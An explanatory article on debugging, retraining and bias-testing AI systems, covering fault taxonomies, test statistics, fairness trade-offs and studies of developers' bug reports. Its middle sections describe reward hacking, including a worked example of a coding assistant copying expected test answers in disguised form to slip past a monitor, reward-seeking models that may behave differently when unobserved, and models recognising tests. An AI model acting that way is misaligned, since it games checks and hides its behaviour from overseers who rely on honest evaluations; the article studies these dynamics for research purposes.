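# How developers find and fix flaws in AI systems: debugging, training changes and bias testing, and how well they work

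## Kinds of flaw in AI systems and the steps of finding and fixing them

An AI system is software whose central part, the model, learned its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. It can crash or lose a file like any other software, but it can also fail in ways that other software does not. For example, a chatbot may invent a court case, or a tool for screening job applications may pass over qualified women. Debugging means finding the cause of a failure and removing it. Training changes alter the examples or scores from which a model learns, and bias testing measures whether a system treats groups of people differently. How well any of these works depends a good deal on where in the system the cause lies, and so on how developers build the system.

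### How a language model is made and served

Much of the current evidence concerns language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants. A language model is a large neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a language model into stages. Developers first collect text and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pretraining, they run the network over this material for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the network predicts badly, the training program adjusts the weights slightly. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant.

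Post-training supplies that. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as well-written answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The score, called the reward signal, may come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from a check that the answer is correct.

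The finished model is one component of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Serving software runs the model on the company's machines and passes requests to it. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation to provide up-to-date information and encourage certain behaviours. Filters may block harmful requests or answers, and other software lets the model search the web, run code or act on a customer's account.

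### Faults and failures

Engineers distinguish a failure from its cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, a fault as the cause, and an error as the incorrect internal state that links the two. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international standard in which a fault is instead the manifestation of an error. For AI systems, two terms are enough. A failure is a wrong or unwanted output or action, and a fault is whatever caused it, in the code, the data, the training or the surrounding product. "Flaw" is a looser word for either a fault or a tendency to fail.

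Two points in the older vocabulary are important for AI. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, so a month without failures is weak evidence that a system has no faults. A system can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification did not adequately describe the system's purpose. A reward signal is a specification prone to this problem, because training raises the score whether or not the score captures what the developers wanted.

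Suppose that a shop runs a chatbot for refunds, and the chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat when the shop allows 30. Very different faults could lie behind that one answer:

- Code: a bug in the training program cuts the last line from every policy document, and the rule on coats stood there.
- Data: the fine-tuning examples include last year's policy.
- Reward: the people who rated answers preferred the ones that pleased customers, so training favoured generous deadlines.
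- Serving: the software trims long conversations to save memory, and trims away the policy.
- Prompt: an instruction to settle every complaint in the first reply leads the model to name a deadline without looking it up.

The customer sees the same failure each time, but the causes need very different repairs. Retraining will not restore a policy that the serving software removes. The product around the model can also have its own faults. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of bugs in software that lets language models carry out tasks, lists configuration bugs, prompting bugs and parsing bugs, in which a program misreads the model's output. It also includes requests that the chosen model cannot fulfil, such as asking a chat model for an image.

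### Why there may be no faulty line, and why failures come and go

Developers can usually hope to trace a failure in conventional software to particular lines of code, but a failure in a trained model may not come from any. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, examined 1,059 records of programmers' problems and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They point out that a network can misbehave even when the code that builds it is free of bugs, because of a badly chosen training setting or an unrepresentative set of examples. Training puts part of the decision logic in the model's weights. A large model has billions of weights, and no single one holds an entry such as "coats: 60 days" that a developer could read and correct.

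In *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance*, Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) draw on their work on an industrial model to compare training data to a program and the model to its compiled form. A developer changes the model's behaviour by editing the examples and training again. They also stress that the comparison is limited, because a change to the coding examples can disrupt behaviour unrelated to code, and nobody can predict which behaviour that will be.

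Ordinary coding mistakes still cause problems, often silently. Humbatova and colleagues interviewed someone who had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order, and the program ran anyway. *Plumbline* (2026), a paper on checking training runs, cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, the libraries developers use to build and train networks. Of these bugs, 24.3% gave incorrect results without a crash. Developers tend to find such faults late, when they evaluate or serve the trained model and have already paid for the training.

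Some failures happen by chance. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and the serving software commonly draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability is exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*. *T* is a setting called the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy refund agent with four possible next steps. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks for clarification with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. It therefore denies about one request in fifty, even if the request and the model stay the same. At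 a temperature of 0.5, it denies about one in a thousand. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one unlucky draw can lead an agent to use a different tool and reach a different outcome.

Switching off the random draw does not fully remove this variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces what remains mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits. Servers handle requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and a different batch size can change the order of addition. In one test, running the same prompt 1,000 times gave 80 different completions. After the company rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 runs gave the same completion. These figures come from a summary of the paper on OpenAI's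 developer forum. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the numerical noise directly and found that it hardly changes probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly changes those between 0.2 and 0.8. Agents' results can also vary because a web page or database may have changed since the last run.

### The repair cycle

A repair usually starts with a report from a user, a tester or an automatic alarm. A developer tries to reproduce the failure, diagnoses the fault, makes a change and verifies that the failure is gone. The developer then checks for regressions, meaning things that worked before the change and fail after it. Someone monitors the new version once it is in use.

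Actual records are less orderly. Adnan, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems*, read 100 closed issues from four open-source AI projects and found signs of reproduction in 42% of them, analysis in 65% and verification in 53%. Developers may have checked more than 53% of their repairs, because the sample includes requests for new features and developers do not write down everything they do. They also did not follow the steps in a strict order, and would retrain, measure, change something and retrain again.

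Randomness makes it harder to reproduce a flaw and to verify a fix. If a failure occurs in one run out of twenty, ten clean runs after a change are weak evidence that the change worked, since an unchanged system would produce them about 60% of the time. Adnan and colleagues describe a TensorFlow issue in which developers struggled to tell whether a patch had improved a model's accuracy, because repeated runs gave different results. Developers in their sample usually handled this problem by doing more runs with different random starting points and applying a statistical test.

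Rajbahadur and colleagues document one pass through most of the cycle in unusual detail. Their model was weak at competitive programming. To separate real weaknesses from bad luck, they ran it three times on 65 Codeforces problems, with three attempts per problem in each run, and kept only the problems it failed on all nine attempts. A problem that the model solves half the time would almost never be kept, and one that it solves a fifth of the time would be kept only about 13% of the time. The team knowingly accepted that most intermittent failures would therefore go unrepaired.

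They then labelled each failure with the concepts it involved, generated new problems on those concepts and used a stronger model to solve them. This produced 9,697 training examples, which replaced weaker examples in the code part of the training data. A patch could ship only if scores on two programming benchmarks rose and scores on two mathematics tests fell by no more than one point.

For a controlled comparison, the team trained on 3,412 of the new examples and ran each version of the model 16 times on every programming benchmark. Compared with a model that had the same further training without the patch, the patched model's share of problems solved at the first attempt was 2.59 percentage points higher on Codeforces and 6.11 points higher on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench result is more persuasive because none of the failures used to make the fix came from that benchmark, which made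 it a held-out test. The mathematics scores stayed within the limit, but the two mathematics tests cover only a narrow range of possible side effects. The patched model also still solved only about 15% of the Codeforces problems at the first attempt.

Debugging in the narrow sense means reproducing and diagnosing a flaw, and also fixing it if the fault is in code. If the fault is in what the model learned, the fix is a training change. Bias testing happens before diagnosis and again after the fix. A rejected applicant cannot tell from her own case whether a system favours men, because the pattern appears only in a comparison across many people. A bias audit can therefore reveal a flaw that no individual could have reported, and repeating the same measurement after the fix shows whether it worked.

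### Where a fix can be made

Once developers know the cause of a flaw, they still have to choose where to fix it. A developer who traces the 60-day answer to old training examples can clean the data and retrain, or add a line to the system prompt the same afternoon and leave the data for the next version. These fixes differ in speed and in how much of the system's use they cover.

| Place of the fix | Speed | Reach |
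|---|---|---|
| Code | Fast for serving software; slow for training software if the model needs retraining | Everyone who uses the corrected program, but a model trained with the fault keeps its effects |
| Data | Slow: needs a training run | Every use of the new model, including behaviour nobody meant to change |
| Reward signal | Slow: needs a training run and often new ratings or checks | Broad, since the score shapes many kinds of answer at once |
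| Weights, by a direct edit or a small add-on | Faster than a new model version | Every copy that receives the update |
| System prompt | Very fast | Only products that use that prompt |
| Output filter | Fast once a filter exists | Only outputs that pass through it; the tendency in the model remains |
| Withdrawal of the model | Very fast if an earlier version is ready | Everyone on a hosted service, who also loses whatever the new version did better |

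*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that halts a training run immediately for an urgent bug fix but holds less pressing code changes until the next interruption or the end of a set period, such as 24 hours. Fixing a flaw by changing the system prompt is quick, but the fix only reaches products that use that prompt. Anthropic periodically updates the system prompt in its apps, but these updates do not apply to the interface through which other companies build on Claude, so a customer's own product could go on failing in a way that the Claude app no longer does.

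Retraining reaches further, but major versions are costly and infrequent, and deployed models have known safety problems in the meantime (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Patching LLMs Like Software*, proposes putting a short learned prefix in front of every input as a stopgap. For the model LLaMA-2, the prefix adds only 0.003% to the number of parameters. In the paper's tests on toxic language, bias and harmful requests, it achieved safety improvements comparable to those of better-aligned models. However, the method requires an existing safer model to steer towards. Developers also cannot fully withdraw a model once they have released its weights for download, because nobody can recall them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

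Of the 64 issues that Adnan and colleagues classed as AI issues, 28 needed changes outside production code. Of those 28, 17 concerned library versions or the computing environment, and only 11 involved prompts, data or training settings. Three of the four projects are tools for building or managing models, so the balance may well be different for a finished assistant.

### Three questions to ask of a fix

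To judge a fix, developers need to know whether the failure stopped, both on the cases that prompted the repair and on held-out tests. They also need to know whether it returned in later versions and what else the fix changed.

Controlled experiments are the clearest way to tell whether a fix stopped a failure, because researchers can compare the repaired model with an otherwise similar one on cases they didn't use in the repair. They can report the repair rate, which is the share of previously wrong outputs that the fix corrects. They can also measure new errors with the negative flip rate, which is the share of all test inputs that the model got right before the fix and wrong after it. This rate doesn't include errors on inputs that nobody thought to test.

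An experiment that ends after one change cannot show whether the failure later returned. That requires developers' case reports, incident records, or outside tests that repeat the same measurement on successive versions. Production monitoring and audits of systems in use can catch side effects that no test anticipated. They matter because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, performance in tests before release does not reliably predict performance in the world. Studies of bug reports are good evidence of where faults arise and what developers do about them, but weaker evidence that the repairs worked, because a closed issue records only a developer's judgement that the problem is solved. Theory cannot answer any of the three questions for a particular fix, but it can set limits on how much any finite set of tests could establish.

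## What theory says tests, repairs and fairness measures can show

Suppose the shop has corrected its refund chatbot, then asks it about return deadlines 3,000 times and gets the right answer every time. If those questions resemble what customers really ask, elementary probability supports the conclusion that the failure is now probably rare, but not that it is gone.

### What a clean run rules out

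Let *p* be the chance that the chatbot answers wrongly on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value not rejected satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or equivalently *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

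After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 1 failure in 1,000. On a service with 10 million uses a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 1 in 1,000. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million trials without a failure. A single wrong answer among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

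Repetition can make a test look larger than it is. Suppose the shop wrote 100 questions and asked each one 30 times. If the wording of a question decides whether the chatbot fails, the shop has in effect tested only 100 cases, and the bound is 3%. Choosing among patches also weakens the evidence. If a useless patch has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, a team that tries 20 useless patches, each with a fresh run, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. The team can guard against this by running the chosen patch once more on a held-out test.

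More trials do not help if the tests differ from real use. One possible cause of the 60-day answer was serving software that cuts off the policy when it trims long conversations. If 2% of customers' conversations are long enough to be trimmed but none of the test conversations are, the clean run puts no limit on the failure rate within that 2%. The bound for the whole service becomes about 2.1%, or 210,000 failures a day, and more short tests cannot bring it below 2%. Evaluations have missed real bugs for similar reasons.

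Language models can also break the assumption themselves, since some recognise tests. OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, trials without failures put an upper bound on its failure rate only in such situations.

### How much data a comparison needs

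Before releasing a repaired model, developers usually want to know whether it is better than the old one and whether anything got worse. They compare the models' scores, which are averages over a sample of questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is the typical distance between the measured share and the share the model would answer correctly given unlimited similar questions. An interval of about two standard errors on either side of the score covers the true value roughly 95% of the time.

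*Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) introduces a test of reasoning over long texts in several languages. It uses this formula and concludes that 250 or more questions per language give reliable results. At 50% accuracy, 250 questions give a standard error of 3.2 percentage points and a confidence interval that extends about six points each way, so a test of that size can detect only large differences.

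Many published scores come without error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls them "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer evaluations. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that a two-point gap between models on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. With 3,000 separate questions for each model and accuracy near 80%, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 1.03 points, so a two-point gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If analysts count repeated answers to the same question as independent, they underestimate the standard error. *evalci* cites earlier work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the naive ones. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a threefold correction is equivalent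 to losing eight ninths of the questions.

Failures that are already rare need still larger samples. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change in the failure rate (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the old rate is *p₁* and the new rate is *p₂*, each version needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

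trials. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, this comes to roughly 43,000 trials per version. A rise from 1% to 2% needs only about 2,300, because the required number depends on the square of the difference. At 10 million uses a day, the smaller rise means 20,000 extra failures daily, yet a test with 2,000 trials per version would detect it only about 9% of the time. "No significant regression" on a test of that size is almost no reassurance. A live service collects 43,000 uses in minutes, so monitoring could find a change that testing before release had no realistic chance of finding, provided that someone or something can recognise a failure when it occurs.

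Running both versions on the same questions reduces the noise in the comparison, sometimes greatly, because the noise then comes only from questions on which the two versions disagree. Suppose a model improves from 80% to 82% on 3,000 questions. If the new version corrects 3% of the answers and breaks 1%, the standard error of the gain is 0.36 points and the improvement is beyond reasonable doubt. If it corrects 12% and breaks 10%, the standard error is 0.86 points and the same gain is only modestly convincing. The share of answers that a fix breaks is called the negative flip rate. Reporting it gives readers a measure of the fix's side effects and part of what they need to judge the headline gain.

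### Forecasting failures too rare to count

Counting failures discards information about how likely they are. One question might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer and another a 1 in a billion chance, but trying each once will almost certainly produce only harmless answers. Developers can instead calculate the probability of a particular bad answer by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token in the answer.

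*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) builds on this idea. The researchers estimated the probability that each query in a small sample would produce a given unwanted behaviour. They looked at how the largest of these probabilities rose as they added queries, and extended that trend using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. The forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation had used.

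A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), gives the formula for one such forecast. Let *F* be the share of queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at or below some threshold. The chance that at least one of *n* independent queries exceeds the threshold is 1 − *Fⁿ*. If 99.9% of queries are at or below it, the chance is about 10% for 100 queries, 63% for 1,000 and nearly 100% for 10,000. The researchers split 7,725 queries into an evaluation set (30%) and a simulated deployment set (70%), and found that estimates from the evaluation set could model the risk in the deployment set.

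These forecasts do not require millions of trials, but they still assume that tests resemble use. Both sets in the 2026 paper came from the same 309 queries, each with 25 paraphrases, and real customers' queries will vary more than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* relies on past queries being representative of future ones, and suggests building tests from earlier usage or a small trial release. Developers can instead search for inputs that make the model fail. This does not require a representative sample, but it can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and can miss common ones if the search covers the wrong inputs.

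### How a repair can replace one failure with another

Statistics like these apply to any repair. Repairs made by reinforcement learning have a further problem, because training also reinforces answers that the reward signal overrates. Developers who notice an overrated kind of answer can subtract points for it. But the deduction applies only where the scoring procedure detects that kind of answer, so the new score still only approximates what they want.

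*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning to natural selection among a model's behaviours. In simple theoretical models, the behaviours' shares follow the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. If behaviour *i* makes up a share *xᵢ* of attempts and earns reward *rᵢ*, its share changes at the rate *xᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*), where *r̄* is the average reward. After training for *t*, each share is proportional to its starting value times exp(*rᵢt*).

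A made-up example shows what can follow. A coding assistant earns one point when its program passes a set of tests:

- In 90% of attempts it tries to solve the task honestly and passes 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.60.
- In 9% it openly copies the expected answers into the program and always passes.
- In 1% it copies them in disguised form, which occasionally breaks the program, for an average reward of 0.95.

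The developers add a monitor and subtract one point for each cheat it catches. It catches every open cheat but only a tenth of the disguised ones. The average rewards are now 0.60 for honest work, 0 for open cheating and 0.85 for disguised cheating. By *t* = 4, total cheating has fallen from 10% of attempts to under 4%, and someone who stopped the experiment then would have concluded that the penalty worked. Open cheating then nearly disappears, but disguised cheating rises to 12% of attempts at *t* = 10 and to half at *t* = 18.

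Penalties can still work. In the example, honest work is the better strategy if the monitor catches more than 35% of disguised cheats. A heavier penalty would also work, provided that the monitor rarely flags honest programs. The outcome depends on how well the monitor detects disguised cheating, which is what developers find hardest to measure.

*Fixed or just hidden?* acknowledges that the comparison with natural selection is imperfect. The replicator equation only changes how common existing behaviours are. Real training adjusts the weights in whatever direction raises the expected reward, so a penalty can create a concealed behaviour that the model never showed before. Behaviours also share weights, so selecting for or against one can change others.

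Shared weights can even make a trait change in the opposite direction from the one its covariance with reward predicts. Under the replicator equation, the average level of any trait changes at a rate equal to that covariance, so traits that go with high reward spread. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) examined the length of a model's answers during training. In two of its three settings, longer answers to a given question tended to receive less reward, but training still made answers longer. This happened because a network changes much more readily in some directions than in others. Weighting each direction by how readily the network moves in it correctly predicted the early change in all three settings. Forecasting a new reward's side effects therefore requires knowing how readily the network changes in each direction, as well as which behaviours currently score well.

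### The prediction about varied training

A developer whose model has learned narrow tricks might widen the range of training tasks so that no single trick works on all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, suggests that this could encourage reward-seeking, a strategy that works across many tasks. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they checked it against several training setups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours such broadly useful strategies.

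Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model earns high reward through actions its designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what would earn high reward and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model may see that it could pass some tests by cheating, expect a grader to notice, and do the work properly instead. Because this is the behaviour the developers wanted, no test of behaviour under grading would reveal a problem, but the model might behave differently when it expects no grader.

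An earlier toy model from Apollo, *Physics of RL*, shows why variety could matter. It makes these assumptions:

- Every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or does not.
- The model can become equally good at a task either way, and improves faster at whichever approach it uses more.
- What it learns on one task carries over to others, and more so between similar tasks.
- Getting better at the direct approach does not help the reward-seeking one.
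- Training covers all the tasks in parallel.

On a single task, reward-seeking beats the direct approach if it starts with an advantage that the direct approach does not quickly make up, or if the model improves at it much faster. Each added task gives more opportunity for what the model learns on one task to help on others. A trick for one task gains little from this, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards may be useful on all of them. If reward-seeking helps on average and carries over at least as well as direct skills, a large enough variety of tasks makes it dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

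*Physics of RL* itself calls several of these assumptions strong and unrealistic. One reader objected that the model ignores how hard a skill is to learn. Accounting for this could strengthen the prediction, because a general habit of reward-seeking might be easier to learn than hundreds of separate skills. But if reward-seeking only works on top of those skills, it may not be worth learning.

The measurements so far are mixed. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI reported that over one long training run of OpenAI's o3, later versions increasingly sided with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A result from one open model cannot refute the theory, which concerns how the pressure varies with the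 training, but it is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

Bias testing faces a limit that more data cannot remove. People mean several different things by equal treatment, and in most realistic cases a system cannot satisfy all of them at once. Take a tool that predicts which defendants the police will arrest again, and flags some of them as high risk. Three definitions are common:

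- Demographic parity: the tool flags the same share of every group.
- Equalized odds: among people who are later rearrested, the tool misses the same share of every group (the false negative rate, FNR), and among people who are not, it wrongly flags the same share of every group (the false positive rate, FPR).
- Calibration: a score means the same thing in every group, so that of the people who score 0.7, 70% are later rearrested. For a plain flag, the counterpart is an equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are later rearrested.

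The conflict became well known through COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. ProPublica showed that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, and the company that made COMPAS replied that a high score was equally predictive for both groups. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Alexandra Chouldechova, 2017) showed why both claims could be true.

Her proof takes a few lines. Let a group have *N* members, and let *p* be its base rate, the share who are later rearrested. The tool rightly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) people. Since these make up a share PPV of everyone it flags, the number wrongly flagged is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who are not rearrested gives

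FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, everything on the right-hand side is equal except *p*/(1 − *p*), which rises with *p*. Groups with different base rates must therefore have different false positive rates, unless the tool's flags are never wrong or it never correctly flags anyone.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
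| Later rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The tool also fails demographic parity, since it flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other. If the developers required a 5% false positive rate for group A and kept the PPV at 80%, the tool could correctly flag only 100 of the 500 people in that group who will be arrested, and its false negative rate would rise to 80%.

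Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. If people who are later rearrested also have the same average score *y* in every group, and people who are not have the same average *x*, then *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, or *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*, in each group. Either *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so prediction is perfect, or *p*/(1 − *p*) equals *x*/(1 − *y*) in every group, so the base rates are the same.

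Both theorems concern exact equality, but near equality is often possible. With base rates of 30% and 25% and the table's PPV and FNR, the false positive rates are 8.6% and 6.7%. An auditor would need about 3,000 people without a later arrest in each group to detect that gap reliably. Better prediction also narrows the gap. At the original base rates of 50% and 20%, a tool with a PPV of 95% and an FNR of 5% has false positive rates of 5% and 1.25%. Where base rates differ widely and prediction is mediocre, as in the table, the gaps stay large and someone has to choose which measures to equalize.

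The choice of fairness measure can depend on which error does more harm. If a flag keeps someone in jail, a wrong flag is the more serious error, which is a reason to equalise false positive rates across groups. If a flag leads to a medical check or extra help at school, the people the tool misses are harmed, so false negative rates matter more. Calibration matters most when a judge or doctor weighs the score with other evidence. The algebra shows only the trade-offs of each choice, and choosing between them is a moral and legal judgement.

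The algebra also relies on recorded outcomes, which may not match what happened. If arrests are used as the record of offences, and the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, equalized odds and calibration will both build that difference into the test. Demographic parity needs no record of outcomes, so it is attractive where the records are suspect. Audits of hiring tools often report a related figure, the impact ratio. But demographic parity counts every difference in selection as unfair, including one that reflects a real difference in what the tool is meant to predict.

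## Studies of bug reports and of developers at work

Theory sets limits on what a test can establish, but it doesn't show which faults developers run into or what they do about them. Some researchers have studied these questions by reading the public records that programmers leave when something breaks, and others by asking the programmers.

### Reading records and asking people

The records come mostly from GitHub, where developers store code and discuss problems with it, and from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Researchers collect bugs and the changes that fixed them, then sort the bugs by type, cause and effect. Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* for software built with five popular deep-learning libraries: Caffe, Keras, TensorFlow, Theano and Torch. They found 970 bugs in 2,716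 well-rated Stack Overflow posts and 500 GitHub changes with "fix" in the title.

Sorting the bugs takes a lot of judgement. Two of the researchers labelled them separately, and on the first 5% they agreed about as often as they would have by chance. After a training session on what the labels meant, they scored 82% on a standard measure of agreement, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, and later passed 90%. This shows that two people applied one scheme in the same way, but another team with another scheme could still get quite different percentages from the same bugs.

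Interviews and surveys uncover problems that developers don't post in public, but the samples are small and participants forget details. For *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* (2022), Li, Guo and colleagues gathered 87 survey responses and interviewed seven senior practitioners. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn and Yang gave 18 practitioners a prepared scenario about failures in a computer vision model and asked how they would handle it. These 18 described very different workflows, so a few interviews cannot establish what developers normally do.

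### The faults that developers report

In the 2019 study, data bugs were the most common type on Stack Overflow, at 26%. They occur when the input has the wrong format or has not been cleaned and prepared. One program crashed because its function for reading image files returned a list containing one number, when the next step needed the number itself. Bugs in the logic of the model's structure came second. API bugs occur when a library's interface (the set of commands it offers) changes or does not work as the programmer expects. For example, the setting for the number of passes over the training data has different names in different versions of Keras, and a program that uses the wrong name stops with an error.

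Islam and colleagues also looked for root causes and found that wrong model settings or structure caused about 24% of the bugs on average. Adding a related group, in which the model runs but performs badly, brings the total to more than 43%. In a typical case from the second group, a network for recognising handwritten digits stayed at about 55% accuracy from the second pass over the data to the tenth. An expert suggested a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the change solved the problem.

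About two thirds of the Stack Overflow bugs crashed the program. The share among all AI faults is probably lower, because programmers can ask about an error message but may never notice that a model is three points less accurate than it should be.

The study's argument that bugs follow much the same pattern on Stack Overflow and GitHub is weak. Statistical tests found no significant difference for almost all categories, but each test compared only five libraries on each site, and some of the differences are very large. For TensorFlow, interface changes caused 9% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 58% of those on GitHub, while data bugs made up 30% on Stack Overflow and none on GitHub. One GitHub change can also fix many bugs, and 348 of the 555 GitHub bugs came from 100 changes to Keras projects, so overall GitHub figures largely reflect Keras.

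Humbatova and colleagues used both designs, which makes it possible to see what each one misses. Their 1,059 public records yielded 149 faults specific to deep learning, and their 20 interviews yielded another 226. They sorted these 375 faults into 92 kinds under five headings:

| Heading | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The choice and arrangement of the network's layers | A team expected to need at least four layers in each part of its network, and half as many worked better |
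| Tensors and inputs | Arrays of numbers with the wrong shape, type or format | A developer used an array with its dimensions swapped |
| Training | Training data, its preparation and the settings of the training run | Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, by a factor of 10 or 100 moved accuracy by up to 10–15% |
| GPU usage | The chips that do the training | The program refers to the wrong chip |
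| API | Use of the library's commands | A necessary command is missing or in the wrong place |

The most common faults differed between the two sources. In the public records, the most frequent was an array of the wrong shape, with 21 cases against 5 in the interviews. Too little training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the records. Wrong labels in the training data came up 12 times in the interviews and once in the records. A survey of 21 other developers suggests that the interviews are the better guide to which faults give developers the most trouble. Of those surveyed, 95% had met problems with training data, and 78% of these said the problems took a lot of effort to find and fix. Two thirds had met arrays of the wrong shape, but none of them rated the effort as high.

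The gap exists because a stranger can spot an array with the wrong shape in ten lines of code, but cannot see that a hospital's scans have the wrong labels. Some of the interviewees were among the most active answerers on Stack Overflow, and they agreed that its questions do not fully represent the problems of real projects, with one describing the two as "two worlds, completely different worlds".

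Taxonomies like these also cover only a small part of what breaks in an AI project. When Humbatova and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen GitHub records of fixes and problems, 97 concerned ordinary programming rather than deep learning. They excluded such records, along with failures caused by new library versions. The 2019 study counted those version failures, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

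### What developers change, and what the changes break

Islam, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks*, studied how people had fixed the same 970 bugs. They found usable fixes for 667 of them, 320 from Stack Overflow and 347 from GitHub. Only four of the 28 categories in an older classification of conventional software fixes applied, and the researchers identified 15 patterns of their own.

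On Stack Overflow, the most common fix was changing the dimensions of the data (18.8%), followed by changing the connections in the network (17.8%). On GitHub, the most common was adapting code to a new version of a library (17.6%). One of the 15 patterns is adding code that prints statistics during training, which may help the developer locate the fault but doesn't fix it.

Of 59 fixes to data dimensions, 11 resized the data, and seven of those made it smaller. Shrinking an image discards information, and the researchers cite evidence that it also makes a network easier to fool with slightly altered images. They found no warning of this risk in the posts they studied.

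To measure side effects more broadly, Islam and colleagues read the replies to 100 randomly chosen Stack Overflow fixes. In 29 cases, the fix solved the original problem but introduced at least one new bug, usually of a different type. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be between 20% and 38%. About a third of the new bugs came from changes to a library's interface, so some of these fixes may have worked when posted and failed only for later readers with a newer version. The count also leaves out any bugs that nobody reported in the replies. Either way, an accepted answer is poor evidence that a fix has no side effects.

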